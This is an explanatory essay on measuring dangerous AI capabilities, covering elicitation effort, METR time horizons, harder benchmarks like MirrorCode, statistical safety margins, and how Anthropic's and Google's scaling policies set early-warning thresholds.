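If the score rises from 40% at 25 million tokens to 43% at 50 million, g is about 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a g below one point as a sign that the curve is levelling off. By that standard, all ten models tested on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds. A flat curve is more reassuring, but it may only mean that this agent software has got stuck.

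### When better software or more tokens made little difference

Some attempts to improve on METR's results have produced almost no gain. METR usually tests models with fairly general agent software, and critics suspected that this software led METR to underestimate the models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that they have optimised for their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether these agents would produce longer time horizons.

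METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, which proposes several actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest. METR then recalculated the time horizons many times on random resamples of the results. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly the 50% expected if the two were equally good. Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have done worse. Neither difference was statistically significant.

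One likely reason is that people normally use these products interactively. In the tests, GPT-5 with Codex often ended by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. METR also found that its scoring software had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and corrected those scores before the comparison.

METR's result is good evidence that its standard software wasn't holding these two models back much on these tasks. It doesn't show that the products are equally good, because METR's intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate difference. METR thinks small changes to the products, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could moderately improve results.

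METR also raised Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the model's estimated horizon barely changed. But the same model was still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's hacking tasks. Hacking may offer more chances to try something, see it fail and try again. METR's set also has few tasks long enough to need that many tokens, which would limit the gain METR could detect.

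The benefit of a larger budget can differ even within cybersecurity. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), models solved more tasks on an offensive test when they had more money to spend, but didn't improve meaningfully on a defensive one. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a larger budget would raise every score, or that if it doesn't help with software engineering or defence, it won't help with attacks.

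### How much elicitation is enough

Evaluators can almost always find another improvement to try, so they have to decide when to stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses a rule that they should put in more effort than an attacker would, after adjusting for the quality of that effort. It describes the rule as probably too conservative and leaves open the question of when to stop.

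AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* suggests matching the elicitation effort to particular attackers, who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing. For an amateur using a public chatbot, the evaluator might try good prompts and ordinary tools. For a state that could steal the model's weights, the evaluator should also remove the model's refusals, train it on similar tasks and allow a very large budget. If the evaluator can't do that work, the model's failures in testing are weak evidence that a state would fail too, and the safety margin has to allow for what the state might achieve.

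## Get evidence about harder tasks

Better elicitation can't help once a model passes every task in the test. The most direct remedy is to add tasks hard enough that the model might fail them. Suppose the evaluator adds ten tasks that would each take a skilled person a month, and the model attempts each one once. If it fails them all, the evaluator can rule out success rates above about 26% on similar tasks. If it passes several, the evaluator learns that the model is much more capable than the two-hour test could show. The evaluator learns more from either result than from another fifty passes on two-hour tasks. The alternatives all require assumptions about tasks the model hasn't attempted, so they should come second.

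### How an outdated test falls behind

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) calculate what happens when evaluators stop adding harder tests. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and assume that evaluators can order their tests by the level of danger each can detect. A test aimed above an AI model's true level never detects the ability, so there are no false alarms. A test aimed at or below that level may detect the ability or miss it. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level any test has detected, so it is a lower bound on the true level.

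Each part of the scale has a sensitivity, r, which is higher where tests are more numerous or more reliable. If the model's true level is yₜ, the chance that the estimate is no higher than y is

P(estimate ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ.

The estimate stays that low only if every test between y and yₜ misses. If sensitivity is a constant k, the chance that all tests across w levels miss is e^(−kw), and the estimate is about 1/k levels too low on average.

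In the main example, the capability threshold is level 5, and AI models improve by one level per period until they reach level 10. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the delays that Bova and colleagues report. They then lower the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The last column below applies their formula to a model at level 10.

| Tests | Chance of never detecting that models crossed the threshold | Average delay if detected, in levels | Average underestimate at level 10, in levels |
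|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive throughout | Below 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sensitive up to level 6, then thin | 9% | Just under 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Weak throughout | 8% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Weak up to level 6, then thin | 41% | 1.27 | 4.6 |

Even very sensitive tests greatly underestimate more capable models if nobody adds harder tasks. A model at level 10 then gets an average estimate of 6.4, not far above the highest level those tests cover.

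The average delay in the table includes only detected crossings, so it can fall when testing gets worse. With weak tests, it drops from 1.5 levels to 1.27 after the harder tests disappear, because many crossings that would have been detected late are never detected at all. If we count each missed crossing as undetected until level 10, the average delay rises from 1.8 levels to 2.8. An evaluator who judged the tests by how quickly past alarms went off could therefore think the tests were improving when they were getting worse.

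Putting all the effort into very hard tests doesn't solve the problem either. When Bova and colleagues swapped the sensitivities, so that testing was less sensitive below level 6 and more sensitive above it, the delay grew by about one level. Evaluators also had little idea how dangerous models were until the models had crossed the threshold. If the threshold lies beyond the point where testing becomes less sensitive, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80%. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current models' level and tests well above it.

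These numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the sensitivity of real tests will usually be difficult. Real dangers also don't fit on one scale, since a model can be good at hacking and poor at laboratory advice. Assuming no false alarms makes the tests look more reliable than they are, because models can pass benchmarks and still do badly at real work. The main conclusion depends only on the weaker assumption that a lower bound can't rise much above the level of the hardest good test.

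### METR's longer tasks

METR followed this pattern in 2026. Its older tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it built a harder set. In November, Kinniment and colleagues used the new tasks to measure 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If one level in the calculation above equaled one doubling, a delay of 2.8 levels would last about ten months.

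The new tasks let METR measure horizons that it couldn't measure with the old ones. But 27 hours is about a sixth of the 160-hour intrusion, so the new set still leaves a large gap for an evaluator worried about a month-long operation. Newsroom America also reports that the lengths of the added long tasks are estimates, so the horizons depend partly on someone's judgment of how long a person would need.

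METR also added open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

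The 27-hour figure therefore applies only to checkable tasks. The result on designing evaluations also suggests that evaluators can't yet rely on the models to write harder tests.

### Weeks of programming in one task

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, contains much longer tasks. The model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing the original code or using the internet. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees. The 25 programs range from small utilities to tools for biology and cryptography.

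Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same. The model took 14 hours and cost $251. A run on another task, one of the largest, lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

METR and Epoch AI had hoped for a test that would last, but models partly saturated it during development. It can still measure further improvement. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56% of tasks solved, and Epoch AI says that nobody has fully solved it.

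Because the programs are open source, models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI checked for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed to rebuild some with them. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the successes, though it may have helped. Epoch AI has published 22 of the 25 tasks and kept three private, so later models may have an advantage on the public ones.

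MirrorCode shows that a task can be very long and still be an easier proxy. At 40 hours a week, gotree is 80 to 680 hours of work, a range that includes the 160-hour intrusion. A pass on gotree is therefore strong evidence that length alone won't stop a model, which removes one common reason for doubting that short-task results extend to long operations. But gotree's goal never changes, nobody interferes, and the original program's output determines whether an answer is right, so a pass is much weaker evidence that the model could carry out the intrusion.

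### Why long tasks are expensive

Someone first has to write a task that takes weeks but has clear instructions, needs no colleagues and produces a result that a computer can mark. In most jobs of that length, people discuss the work with others, revise the goal and depend on systems that a tester can't easily copy. So the longer the task, the more likely it is that making it self-contained will make it unrealistic. MirrorCode avoids some of the work of writing such tasks by using existing programs, which supply the correct answers.

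Timing people costs even more. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. At $300 an hour for specialists, that comes to $960,000, before paying anyone to write the tasks or replacing people who give up. As tasks get longer, fewer people can complete them. Nguyen and Fithian report that even among METR's older and mostly shorter tasks, 29% had no usable human timing, often because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, METR used an expert's figure.

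An estimate takes less work but can be very imprecise. The upper end of Epoch AI's range for gotree is 8.5 times the lower end, or about three doublings. At the current rate of progress, that is the difference between models released eleven months apart.

An evaluator worried about one specific capability may not need to measure how long tasks take people. To find out whether a model can carry out a month-long intrusion, they can build one or two realistic simulations and ask security experts whether these are as hard as the real operation. Human times are useful for placing many tasks on a common scale, but a model that completes the whole simulation has crossed the evaluator's threshold whether the simulation would take a person 100 hours or 250.

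### Partial credit and expert hints

If no harder test is ready, or the model fails the one that is, the evaluator can measure how close the model came to succeeding. The best versions of the rebuilt gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and missed one on a rarely used command for editing dates. Under all-or-nothing marking, these versions still fail, but Epoch AI treats the result as near-perfect, and an evaluator assessing risk should too.

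To test a model on a long attack, evaluators usually divide the work into milestones and start the model from a prepared position at each one. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used milestones and expert hints to test early Gemini models in 2024, when models rarely finished such tasks unaided.

Suppose an attack has four stages, which a model passes 50%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the time. If the model must pass them in order with one try at each, its chance of completing the attack is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.4%. An evaluator who ran only complete attacks would need about 750 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one success. Testing each stage separately ten times would take only 40 short runs.

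Milestones can also reveal progress early. If a later model doubles the earlier model's success rate at each of the four stages, the chance of completing the attack rises sixteenfold, to 6.4%. Both models would probably fail all five of their attempts at the full attack, but their stage results would clearly differ.

This calculation assumes that success at one stage affects the next only by letting the model reach it. The result is too high if the prepared position is tidier than the one the model would have left itself, for example because the right passwords are already in a file. It is too low if the model could skip a stage or retry a failed one. Small samples also add uncertainty, which compounds when the rates are multiplied. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

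Expert hints are another way to measure how far a model is from completing a task. When the model gets stuck, an expert gives it the smallest hint that lets it continue, and the evaluator records how much help it needed. In one version, the model proposes eight actions at each step and the expert picks the best. Each choice provides at most three bits of information, since 2³ is 8. If the model needs this help at five steps, the expert has supplied up to 15 bits. A model choosing at random would make all five choices correctly once in 32,768 attempts, on average.

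That figure assumes only one of the eight actions would have worked each time. If two would have worked, the chance is one in 1,024. The model's own choices may also be much better or worse than random. The number of hints is therefore better for comparing models than for calculating a success rate.

Hints are most informative when the attackers of concern could provide them. If a model needs three suggestions that any experienced hacker would make, it can't attack alone, but it might already let an experienced hacker attack many more targets. An amateur using the same model might fail because they couldn't make those suggestions.

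### Trials with people

Trials that randomly assign people to work with or without a model test skills that written tests leave out, such as noticing bad advice. These trials use volunteers and a harmless stand-in task, so the evaluator has to assume that the volunteers are about as skilled and persistent as the attackers of concern, and that the task is difficult in the same ways as the harmful one.

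A trial can miss a large effect if almost nobody finishes the task. The laboratory trial with 153 novices that CSIS described found no significant effect of AI on completing the work. Suppose a trial of the same size divides people evenly and 5% of those without AI succeed. By a standard calculation, AI would have to raise the success rate to about 19% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If AI doubled the success rate to 10%, the result probably wouldn't be significant.

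If half the people without AI succeeded, the same trial could probably detect a rise to 72%, which is less than 1.5 times the unaided rate. Evaluators should therefore include intermediate tasks that some unaided novices can complete. They should also report the largest effect consistent with the results, because a trial can find no significant effect without ruling out a doubling of the success rate.

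Evaluators can compare people using one model with people using another, instead of with people using no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

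This design suits a developer who already has evidence about an older model and wants to know how much a new one adds. A speed-up can also keep growing after the pass rate reaches 100%, so this measure saturates later. But a ratio between two models doesn't measure the absolute level of danger. If the older model was already very helpful, 1.8 times as much help could be serious, and if it was almost useless, the new one may be too. The pilot's task also gives quick numerical feedback, which laboratory work rarely does, so METR's figure shouldn't be applied to biology.

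### Predicting a time horizon from other benchmarks

The easiest substitute for testing a model on long tasks is to predict its time horizon from its existing scores on other benchmarks. An evaluator can do this if models that do well on those benchmarks also have long time horizons. The prediction assumes that this relationship will hold for a new model, which is likely to be stronger than the models used to find it.

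An independent forecaster tried this in February 2026 for two new models, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. The forecaster started with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one ability score by applying the logistic formula to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Rearranging the formula shows that a score of P on a benchmark with difficulty b and slope a implies an ability of

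θ = b + ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) ÷ a

and the index finds the ability that best fits all the model's scores together. The forecaster added four recent benchmarks, because the new models had few scores on the older ones, and used ten in total. The next step was to fit a line through eight models that METR had already measured:

log h = c + dθ

Here h is the time horizon, and c and d set the line's position and steepness. The forecaster gave stronger models more weight, reasoning that new models would resemble them more closely. The line fitted the latest measured models well.

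The prediction for GPT-5.3 Codex agreed with the average guess of the forecaster's social media followers, 8.7 hours. The prediction for Opus 4.6 was far above their guess of 7.9 hours, mainly because of one very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The forecaster didn't trust this higher prediction, because companies choose which scores to publish and Codex did slightly better (65% against 63%) on the only benchmark with scores for both models. The forecaster's own guesses were 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for Codex.

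Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, and the forecaster repeated the analysis. The new results made ARC-AGI-2 look easier than before and SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, look harder. GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had changed or been retested. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with 11 hours.

In an invented example, a benchmark has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1, so a score of 73% implies an ability of 4. If a new model also does well and the estimated difficulty falls to 2, the same score implies an ability of 3. If each unit of ability doubles the horizon, the horizon predicted from that benchmark halves. The effect is largest when, as here, a model has few scores and the benchmark is so new that few models have taken it.

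The forecaster also noticed that Gemini 3 Pro's measured horizon was 18.5% below the line. Reducing the 11-hour prediction by the same proportion gives about 9 hours. This adjustment is reasonable if Google's models consistently do worse on METR's tasks than on other benchmarks, but one earlier model is weak evidence that they do.

As with time horizons, the evaluator should repeat the calculation with parts of the data left out. If omitting one benchmark or one model moves the prediction across the capability threshold, the prediction alone isn't enough to make the decision.

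The kind of task affects a horizon estimate as much as the method does. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a different set of machine-learning tasks from METR's and gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 37.7 hours, about three times METR's 12. Its estimate is about four times METR's for GPT-5 and about six times for GPT-4. Because the ratio varies, an evaluator can't correct for the difference by dividing every result by the same number. Horizons are growing rapidly on both sets of tasks, and on the WeirdML tasks they double about every five months.

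Predicting a benchmark is also easier than predicting real work. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than one would expect from extrapolating METR's results. A formula that accurately predicts METR's next measurement could still be wrong about what the model can do inside a company or for an attacker.

### Ten times as long is not always ten times as hard

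These predictions usually assume that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of task length, so every tenfold increase in length represents the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 using 26 models' results on METR's 228 older tasks. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, requiring only that it never falls.

Difficulty barely changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, then rose roughly in a straight line for longer tasks. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

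To check the new curve, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group using only the other four. Their method was more accurate than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the finding changes estimates of past AI progress more than estimates for today's strongest models.

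Evidence about harder tasks matters for future models because nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond the longest tasks tested. If difficulty stays flat between 30 and 160 hours, a model that can do week-long tasks may need only a small improvement to manage the month-long intrusion. If difficulty rises steeply, the intrusion may remain out of reach for much longer than the trend suggests. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight-line trend to continue, and a method that assumes a straight line can't detect a bend.

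To look for a bend, an evaluator can estimate each task's difficulty from the results of many models and plot it against the time humans take to do the task. If difficulty rises more slowly or more quickly among the longest tasks than among the rest, the prediction should use the slope for the longest tasks. If there are only a few long tasks, the plot will show that there is little evidence about that slope.

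The same plot can show whether human time predicts difficulty. Human time predicts difficulty well on METR's software tasks, but METR found only a weak relationship for tasks that involve understanding videos. Where the relationship is weak, it is better to compare models by their ability scores without converting them into hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that these scores, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's standard horizons. The horizons can therefore rank models well even where their values in hours are misleading.

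### Check the prediction against later measurements

The evaluator should record a prediction before the measurement, with a range, and specify the task set, success rate, computing budget and method of analysis. Otherwise, it is easy to reinterpret the prediction afterwards to fit the result. The estimates for Opus 4.6 show why these details matter.

| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
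| Forecaster's followers, before METR's result | 7.9 hours |
| Forecaster's adjusted guess, before METR's result | 8.7 hours |
| METR's standard method | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| METR's data with one slope for all models | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| WeirdML tasks | 37.7 hours (21.6 to 62.4) |

The forecaster's guess was 28% below METR's standard result but almost exactly matched the result of the shared-slope analysis. A forecaster who saw both results before choosing which one to use for scoring could report either a clear failure or a success.

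METR's interval was also so wide that every estimate in the table falls inside it. Predictions of 6 hours and 60 hours would both have passed the check, though they would justify very different precautions. An interval that wide can't confirm a prediction, so the evaluator should postpone the verdict until someone has tested the model on harder tasks.

Changing the tasks makes earlier forecasts harder to check. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra called these software forecasts much too conservative. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is close to the original prediction, but it comes from different, harder tasks. METR could score the forecast fairly only by running some of the same models on both sets of tasks.

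Evaluators can check their predictions without waiting for new models by hiding the most recent models' results, predicting them from the older ones and measuring the error. This is a tougher test than measuring how well a trend line fits the results used to draw it, because evaluators need to predict stronger models from weaker ones. Errors are easiest to compare in doublings. For example, the forecaster's 8.7 hours was about half a doubling below METR's 12. If ten such predictions miss by one doubling on average, a new prediction of 20 hours should come with a range of at least 10 to 40. If most of the ten are too low, the evaluator should also raise the new prediction.

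## Add a safety margin to the measured score

A test score describes what one model did on one set of tasks on a particular date. Evaluators usually have to judge something else, such as what that model could do with more skilled users, or what its successor will do before the next round of tests. They leave a safety margin between the score and the capability threshold to allow for this difference. If the test is too easy for the model, no margin is sure to be large enough, because the score puts no upper limit on the model's capability.

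### METR's sequence: measure, adjust, compare

In METR's 2024 protocol for testing dangerous autonomous abilities, the evaluator measures the model's success rates, combines them into one score, and adjusts that score upwards before comparing it with a threshold.

To calculate the score, METR sorts tasks into seven levels by the time they take a person, with each level about four times as long as the one before. The evaluator averages the model's success rate within each level and adds up the averages. If the sum is L, the model's horizon in hours is

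H = 4^L ÷ 60

METR illustrates this with several invented models, including these two.

| Task length | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 4–15 minutes | 0.94 | 0.7 |
| 15–60 minutes | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1–4 hours | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4–16 hours | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 16–64 hours | 0 | 0.3 |
| 64–256 hours | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sum, L | 3.34 | 3.7 |
| Horizon, H | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |

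For the first model, 4^3.34 is about 102 minutes, or 1.7 hours. If a model's success rate declines symmetrically around the 50% point, this method gives roughly the same answer as the 50% time horizon METR later adopted.

The second model's horizon is only 2.8 hours, although it completes a fifth of the month-long tasks. METR would treat such an uneven record as a warning that the score is misleading. An evaluator worried about a 160-hour intrusion should check the success rate on month-long tasks before the overall score.

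The formula lengthens the horizon by 15% for every gain of ten percentage points, whether the model goes from 0% to 10% or from 70% to 80%. METR agreed that the first gain should probably count for more. It defended the formula on the grounds that most of its tasks were routine ones that a model would have to chain together by the dozen, so with a 10% success rate on each it would almost never complete the chain. METR would have treated a task like building a bioweapon differently, because one success in many attempts could be enough.

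The formula also treats tasks longer than any in the test as failures. If the longest task in a test took four hours and a model passed everything, L would be 4 and the horizon would be 4.3 hours, however capable the model was. Tripling that to 13 hours would have no basis, even though it would look cautious.

The adjustment depends on what the developer plans to do next. If it plans to train a larger model, it needs to estimate that model's score. If it plans to publish the weights, it needs to allow for what outsiders could add through further training. METR had rough estimates of elicitation gaps, and proposed experiments to measure how the score rises with computing power and effort.

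To set the threshold, the developer has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how capable a model must be to pose that much risk. METR gave the example of a developer that accepts less than a 1% risk of catastrophe over its lifetime, which might mean accepting less than 0.1% for the next few increases in scale. METR added that most industries would tolerate far less risk.

METR didn't feel able to defend a full set of thresholds, but it offered one provisional figure. It thought that if a model's time horizon was below one hour, keeping, using or releasing the model, or scaling it up fourfold, was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The best models reached about an hour in March 2025, by METR's later method of measurement, so this estimate no longer covers the leading models. METR had described the one-hour figure as very conservative, so passing it didn't show that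 these models were dangerous.

### Compute, months or a lower test score

Developers have expressed safety margins as an amount of training computation, a period of time or a test score set below the threshold.

With a margin of computation, the developer requires that a model would stay below the threshold even if it were scaled up with, say, six times the computation. Developers know how much computation they use, so they can easily tell when they have used up the margin. It is harder to know how much capability a sixfold increase will bring. Better tools and extra training can also improve a model without much more computation.

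If the safety margin is measured in time, the developer requires that models not reach the threshold before the next test, even if progress continues at its current rate. This margin can account for improvements from any source, but more improvement happens in the same number of months when progress speeds up.

An example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) can be used to convert a margin in computation into a margin in time. In the example, training computation and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold a year, so "effective compute", which combines them, grows ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. If progress becomes twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the margin lasts about five months, which would no longer cover a developer that tests every six months.

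Development speed could realistically double. AP (2026) reported in November that, according to METR's analysis, Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for that estimate. In the ninefold example, a sixfold margin could therefore last from a little over three months to seven and a half months.

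A developer can apply the margin by setting an early-warning threshold below the capability threshold. If the capability threshold is a 40-hour horizon and the developer wants a fourfold margin, the early-warning threshold is 10 hours. When a model reaches it, the developer tests the model more closely or takes precautions, although the model may still be well short of danger. The developer should set both thresholds before seeing the result.

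### How Anthropic moved from a number to a forecast

The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) included two safety margins. The company would look for warning signs of dangerous capabilities during training, with a sixfold buffer for further scaling. It would also count a model as dangerous if techniques costing less than 1% as much as its training could make it dangerous.

Epoch AI estimates that some techniques within that 1% limit improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would, so overlooking one could use up most or all of the sixfold buffer.

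Anthropic had trouble applying the number. In its review of the policy's first year, still available in Anthropic (2026), the company admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It couldn't confidently predict how far a model was from the threshold, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed little risk while capabilities rose smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

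In October 2024 the company dropped the sixfold buffer and instead required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to prioritize frequent testing over good testing.

Both decisions were reasonable, because a sixfold buffer that nobody can measure gives false confidence, and a rushed test can miss more than a late one. But without a number, outsiders can't easily check whether the margin is adequate, and a longer interval between tests requires a larger margin. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR recently estimated, they grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six.

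The same revision turned one threshold into a "checkpoint", which is effectively an early-warning threshold. If a model could copy itself and survive independently, the new policy would require more testing and faster preparation, whereas the old one would have required stronger safeguards.

Developers need to say which kind of threshold they mean. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accused the company of describing a real threshold as a "yellow line" in its report on Claude 3 Opus. A commenter on the company's side replied that the difference was only terminology. The terminology matters because crossing a capability threshold calls for safeguards, and crossing a yellow line calls only for a closer look.

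By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but had to rely on assessments more subjective than it wanted. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Acting early also provides a safety margin, without anyone having to measure how far a model is from the threshold.

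Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December.

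Version 3.4 has no numerical buffer. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report may describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. The information in one report could therefore be seven months old when the next appears, long enough for horizons to grow almost fourfold at the current rate. Anthropic reduces this gap by publishing a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of identifying an internal model that poses significantly greater risks.

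One of the policy's thresholds also allows for future progress. Anthropic considers the threshold for automated AI research met if it observes "or expects" progress at double the earlier rate, and automation is a plausible main cause. A developer using that definition can act on a forecast before any model has passed a test.

On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the statements can both be true, because the later one is about the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

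Others thought the warning could have come sooner. Four days before Anthropic's announcement, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

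Those two findings are consistent, since an early-warning threshold should be crossed while the risk is still low. The delay is more worrying, because METR published its view almost four months after the date it was assessing, and at the current rate horizons double in less time than that. An evaluator should therefore count time from the date of the test, including the time it takes to analyse and review the result.

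### Google's alert thresholds

Google has relied mainly on early-warning thresholds. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its framework, it promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to be warned before a model reached a critical capability level, its term for a capability threshold. If a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

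Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) still uses "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google therefore ties the size of the margin to the testing schedule, which is sensible, although the framework's description of the process gives no number for the margin. If progress speeds up and the "safety buffer" becomes too small, Google may test more often or change the alert threshold.

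Google also recognises that the margin for elicitation should depend on the threat. Criminals or states may work much harder to bring out a dangerous ability than Google does in its tests, so those tests need to be conservative. But Google doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort than it does into using its models for AI research, so for that capability it can use evidence from its own work and allow less for what others might achieve.

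A weakness is that Google may respond to an alert by raising the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable. This is reasonable when better tests show that the first warning came too early, but much less reasonable if the company reconsiders the same evidence and decides to accept a smaller margin. METR warned in its 2024 protocol that developers who revise a test after a model crosses its threshold will be under pressure to get the result they want, and recommended scrutiny by independent experts. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, also criticises the company's reliance on internal judgment.

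The April 2026 update added "tracked capability levels", which are lower than the critical ones. They cover abilities that could cause significant harm, though less than the severe harm associated with critical levels. A model that reaches a tracked level needs safeguards in proportion to that harm. Google uses early-warning tests for tracked levels too, to see whether a model is approaching them.

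### A worked example with a 40-hour threshold

Suppose a developer sets its capability threshold at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours and tests its models every three months. Its latest model has a measured horizon of 8 hours. The evaluator makes three allowances, and the figures for the first two are invented for this example.

| Allowance | Factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling uncertainty | 2 | The upper end of the 95% interval is twice the estimate |
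| Elicitation | 1.5 | Other people might get a horizon up to 1.5 times as long |
| Growth before the next test | 1.78 | Three months of growth with a doubling time of 3.6 months: 2^(3/3.6) |

The simplest method is to multiply everything:

8 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.78 ≈ 43 hours

This is above the threshold, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that a model will reach it before the next test.

But the test would have to be unlucky in two ways for both of the first two factors to apply in full. If the errors are independent, the evaluator can combine them in logarithms, much as engineers combine independent measurement errors:

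√((ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 0.80, and e^0.80 ≈ 2.23

The combined factor is 2.23 instead of 3, which gives

8 × 2.23 × 1.78 ≈ 32 hours

This is below the threshold. The same measurements therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on how the evaluator combines them.

The second method assumes that both factors are upper limits with the same level of confidence, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The combined factor then has the same 2.5% chance of being too small as each separate factor. A factor of 3 would have only a 0.4% chance of being too small, so multiplying everything is a stricter standard. An evaluator might want that standard for a catastrophic harm but should choose it deliberately.

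METR's protocol generally asks for 95% confidence that a model is below the threshold, even where the acceptable risk of catastrophe is far below 5%. METR chose this level because crossing the threshold doesn't make a catastrophe certain, and a model that crosses it unnoticed is probably only just above it. METR also expected more uncertainty about where the threshold should be than about which side of it the model was on, and reducing the sampling error wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the threshold.

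#### When an allowance counts in full

The choice between 32 and 43 hours depends mainly on whether the elicitation factor corrects a known bias or allows for a possible one. Suppose the evaluator discovers after the test that the software was cutting off the model's work, and that fixing it makes the horizon 1.5 times as long. The bias is now known, so the best estimate of the model's horizon is 12 hours, and applying the other two factors to it gives 43 hours. Combining the 1.5 factor with the sampling error in logarithms would treat the known bias as uncertain.

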